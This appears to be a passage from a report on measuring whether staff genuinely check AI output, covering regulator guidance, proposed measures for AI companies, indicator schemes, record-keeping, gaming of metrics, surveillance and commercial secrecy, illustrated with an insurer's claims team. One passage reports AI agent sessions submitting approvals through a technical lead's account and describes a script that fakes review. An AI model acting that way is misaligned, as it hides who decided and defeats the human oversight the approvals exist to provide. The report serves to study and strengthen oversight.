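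The ICO expects employers that automate recruitment decisions to test regularly for bias and review the results monthly, according to Mondaq. These tests can show that a system treats groups of applicants differently, but not whether anyone reads its recommendations.

More specific requirements may follow. Inside Privacy reported that the ICO began consulting on new draft guidance on 31 March. The ICO's accompanying impact assessment (2026) noted evidence that organizations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The regulator also asked for evidence about AI agents by 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that logging was among the topics and that the answers will inform a statutory code.

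### Proposed measures for AI companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization GovAI, is more concrete. It proposes 14 measures for companies that build advanced AI and increasingly use it in their own research. Four of them directly concern unchecked output and could work in other organizations too.

One measure is a survey about major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Staff would report whether an AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted without significant changes. They would also report what oversight there had been. A company could add these questions to the form managers already use to approve such decisions.

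Software would classify the activity on researchers' screens and report how much of their time went to reviewing AI output. For retrospectives on defects, the company would take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses. It would record what review each item had received, how serious any defects were, and whether someone found them during review, afterwards or only once the work was in use. A permission list would set out which actions an AI may take and what human approval each needs.

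Chan and colleagues rate how feasible each measure is and how sensitive the results would be:

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lists | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Time spent reviewing | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| AI use in major decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Retrospectives on defects | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |

The rating for the survey is inconsistent with the paper's recommendations to companies, which include the survey among the most feasible starting points, along with time tracking and permission lists. Retrospectives need the most effort, according to the same recommendations.

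A permission list is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative about checking. It can show that a person must approve an action, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the approval may be perfunctory. Retrospectives come closest to measuring what gets past reviewers. They are difficult because staff must agree on what counts as a defect, track which parts of a document an AI wrote, and distinguish a quick glance from a detailed audit.

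Retrospectives can also overstate how well review works in an organization that seldom looks for errors after release. Suppose 100 of the insurer's sampled drafts are wrong. Handlers stop 20 of them, customers' complaints reveal another 20, and nobody discovers the other 60. The insurer would conclude that review had caught 20 of 40 errors, or 50%, when the true catch rate was 20%. If it then made complaining harder, and complaints revealed only 10 errors, its apparent catch rate would rise to 67%. To avoid this, the insurer should have a specialist audit the sampled drafts that handlers approved, instead of waiting for complaints.

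### Two indicator schemes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes indicators that any organization could use, pairing each of seven conditions for effective human review with something to measure. For vigilance, the organization compares how often reviewers override the AI with the AI's measured error rate, and tracks the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. For authority to stop the system, it records how long a shutdown takes in a practice exercise.

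The paper argues that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output. That holds only if the person has had errors to catch. If the AI gets 0.1% of drafts wrong, a handler who approves 200 in a row has an 82% chance of having seen no errors.

Another indicator is the share of decisions for which reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The insurer's handlers could do this for a small random sample of claims, since deciding every claim before seeing the draft would defeat the purpose of the AI.

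The scheme also tests whether reviewers share the AI's blind spots. The organization measures the share of the AI's errors that reviewers miss and divides it by the share of errors they miss from an independent source. If reviewers miss 80% of the AI's errors and 40% of the others, the ratio is 2, which suggests a shared blind spot, whereas a ratio of 1 suggests none. Both sets must contain the same kinds of error, because otherwise a high ratio may only mean that the AI's errors were harder to spot. The paper reports no new data on any of these indicators and leaves each organization to decide what results are acceptable.

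Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, uses usage logs to sort staff into five stages of adopting an AI tool. People start at "Notice" when they have access to the tool and reach "Attempt" when they first use it. "Navigate" requires use in at least three different weeks. "Transform" requires six active weeks, a task success rate of at least 55%, and sessions of 12 or more turns at least 60% of the time. To reach "Embed", people must also have used the tool in at least 90% of the weeks since they started.

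Young intends "Embed" to identify people whose output would suffer without the tool. But the threshold detects only regular use, and people may regularly use a tool they could easily do without. To confirm dependence, the insurer would still have to take the tool away.

The thresholds have not been tested on real workers. Young tried them on six simulated groups of 167 users, and the software identified the intended pattern in each. As Young acknowledges, the thresholds and the simulated groups were developed together, so the result shows that software can calculate the stages but not that they describe real offices. Combining the stages into a single score can also hide differences between groups. In the trial, two groups scored 49.9 out of 100, although one used the AI successfully in short sessions and the other used it in long sessions and mostly failed.

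Young's scheme would also miss a decline in checking. Suppose that in June the claims team stops opening policies to check the AI's drafts, and the software counts each letter sent as a successful task. The team's use of the AI would still look as steady and successful. The scheme in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* could detect the change, because handlers would reject fewer drafts while an audit found that the AI was wrong as often as before.

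Young recognizes this gap and proposes recording whether each piece of AI work went out without review, or whether a person accepted it, overrode it, took over the task or abandoned it. Young has not built this part. Many systems do not link a person's decision to the AI output that preceded it, and there are no good figures on how often each outcome occurs.

### What to keep on file

To calculate these indicators, an organization has to save evidence as it works. The insurer should keep the AI's draft alongside the final letter, and record which version of the AI wrote it and which documents the handler opened. It should also note which checks were automated and whether a person or software submitted the approval. When a handler rejects a draft, recording a short reason would help the insurer distinguish errors from differences of judgment. When an error is discovered later, the insurer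 should record the date and who found it.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, recommends a similar list, including rejection rates, reasons for rejection and review time. Ahn warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight and advises organizations to examine individual cases as well.

Following the EU's rule on logs would not be enough to preserve this evidence, because the rule covers only logs that a high-risk AI system generates itself and that the organization controls. If the insurer's claims software records which policies handlers open, the insurer could keep every AI log for six months and still delete those records, which are the best evidence of checking.

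### Quotas, idle screens and scripts

Any of these numbers can become less informative once people have a reason to improve it, a problem called Goodhart's law. Young expects this to happen with adoption scores, because staff who know their employer is tracking AI use can hold long sessions with an AI without relying on it for anything.

Suppose an audit finds that 5% of the claims team's drafts are wrong, and the manager tells handlers to reject 5%. They can comply by checking the drafts or by rejecting 500 at random:

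| | Handlers who check | Handlers who fill the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts rejected | 500 | 500 |
| Wrong drafts rejected | 450 | 25 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 50 | 475 |
| Escaped errors | 50 | 475 |

Comparing the override rate with the audited error rate usually reveals a poor quota. An override rate below the error rate means some wrong drafts went out, and one above it means handlers rejected some correct drafts. The comparison fails here because the quota happens to match the error rate. The manager should therefore avoid setting a target and withhold the latest audit result from the handlers.

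The insurer can also have a specialist re-examine 50 of the rejected drafts, which would take about 25 hours. About 45 of the 50 would be wrong if the handlers had checked the drafts, but only two or three would be if they had rejected drafts at random. This test is hard to cheat because handlers can do well on it only by finding drafts that are wrong.

Edit rates are easier to manipulate. A handler who needs to edit more letters can change "Dear" to "Hello" in each one. Counting only changes to the decision, the amount or the reasons would prevent this, but handlers could still reword the reasons needlessly. The insurer should compare the edit rate with the error rates of the drafts and the finished letters. If handlers edited 40% of the drafts but errors fell only from 5% to 4.9%, the edits did little to improve accuracy.

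Handlers can meet a minimum review time by leaving a draft open while they do something else. Adding up the recorded times can reveal this. If the log shows seven minutes for each of 10,000 drafts, the total is 1,167 hours. If the team worked only 1,120 hours, some handlers must have had several drafts open at once or left them open outside working hours. At six minutes per draft, the total would be only 1,000 hours and this check could miss the same behavior, so the insurer would also need to see whether longer review times came with a higher catch rate.

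A script could defeat several measures at once by opening each policy, waiting six minutes and pressing "approve". The log would show a full review. At Bashi AI, agent sessions submitted approvals through the technical lead's account, so the approval rule was met but nobody could tell who had decided. Giving software its own accounts would make automated approvals easier to identify, as long as staff did not let it use theirs.

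Combining several numbers from the same log offers little protection against gaming, because one script can produce all of them. It is safer to pair a number from the log with evidence from another source, such as planted errors, because a script that approved everything would catch none of them.

These pairings work only if the people under review do not control the evidence. A specialist who reports to the claims manager may feel pressure to classify errors as differences of opinion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore includes reporting lines and conflicts of interest among its indicators. The same problem arises between companies and governments. Chan and colleagues warn that AI companies might understate how much they have automated if they fear the government will intervene.

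### Surveillance of staff

Employees may object that measuring how they check AI output means watching them work. The objection is strongest for time tracking, since the software would have to read their screens. If the software used AI to judge how well individuals checked, the EU might treat it as a high-risk employment system and apply the oversight rules for such systems.

Young proposes reporting results only for groups, arguing that scoring individuals would turn the system into surveillance and damage the trust that honest data depends on. The scheme therefore reports no results for groups of fewer than 50 people or periods shorter than 60 days.

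A minimum group size matters because people can sometimes work out one person's result from a group average. Suppose the eight handlers on the claims team do equal amounts of work and leave an average of 25% of drafts unopened. The next month one handler is on leave, and the average for the other seven is 20%. If those seven have not changed how they work, anyone who sees both figures can calculate that the absent handler leaves 60% of drafts unopened (8 × 25 minus 7 × 20).

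Under Young's rule, the insurer could not report on the claims team separately and would have to combine its results with those of other departments. A serious problem in one small team might not show in the combined figure. Group reporting also makes it impossible to identify a handler who needs training. The insurer could let handlers see their own results privately, but that would help only those willing to act on them. These drawbacks are acceptable for most purposes, because an average is enough to show that a workload is too heavy or that a screen is badly designed.

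### Commercial secrecy

Companies may fear that competitors, customers or regulators will use the results against them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that data on major decisions could reveal a company's strategy, retrospectives could expose poor oversight, and detailed permission lists could help attackers find weaknesses.

They suggest that companies disclose sensitive figures only to certain outsiders, such as auditors or key government officials, and that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with results combined across the industry. Combining results protects individual companies but can hide one that leaves far more AI output unchecked than the rest. If nine companies each leave 5% unchecked and a tenth leaves 55%, the average is 10%. An auditor who could see each company's results would notice the tenth.

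Confidential figures may still be wrong, and the public cannot check them. Chan and colleagues propose that independent organizations corroborate companies' results or collect the data themselves. This answers the secrecy objection better than combining results does, because outsiders can verify the evidence without publishing it. Chan and colleagues' suggestions for government reporting include the survey on major decisions but leave out the retrospectives. A government that followed these suggestions could learn how much AI influences a company's decisions without learning how many errors its reviewers miss.

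### Time taken from the work

Measurement can also take up time that people need for checking. The claims team needs 1,000 of its 1,120 monthly hours to fully check all 10,000 drafts. If handlers also spent one minute filling in a form about each draft, the forms would take another 167 hours. The team would then be about 47 hours short, and about 470 drafts would go unchecked.

Asking about a random sample of 200 drafts instead would take less than three and a half hours. Chan and colleagues also recommend random samples for retrospectives, and they expect AI tools to make time tracking much easier. The insurer can collect other evidence with almost no extra work for handlers, such as saved drafts and a record of which documents they opened. Audits take more work, but a specialist can do them without adding to the handlers' queue, and the insurer can concentrate them on refusals of large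 claims, where an uncaught error does the most harm.
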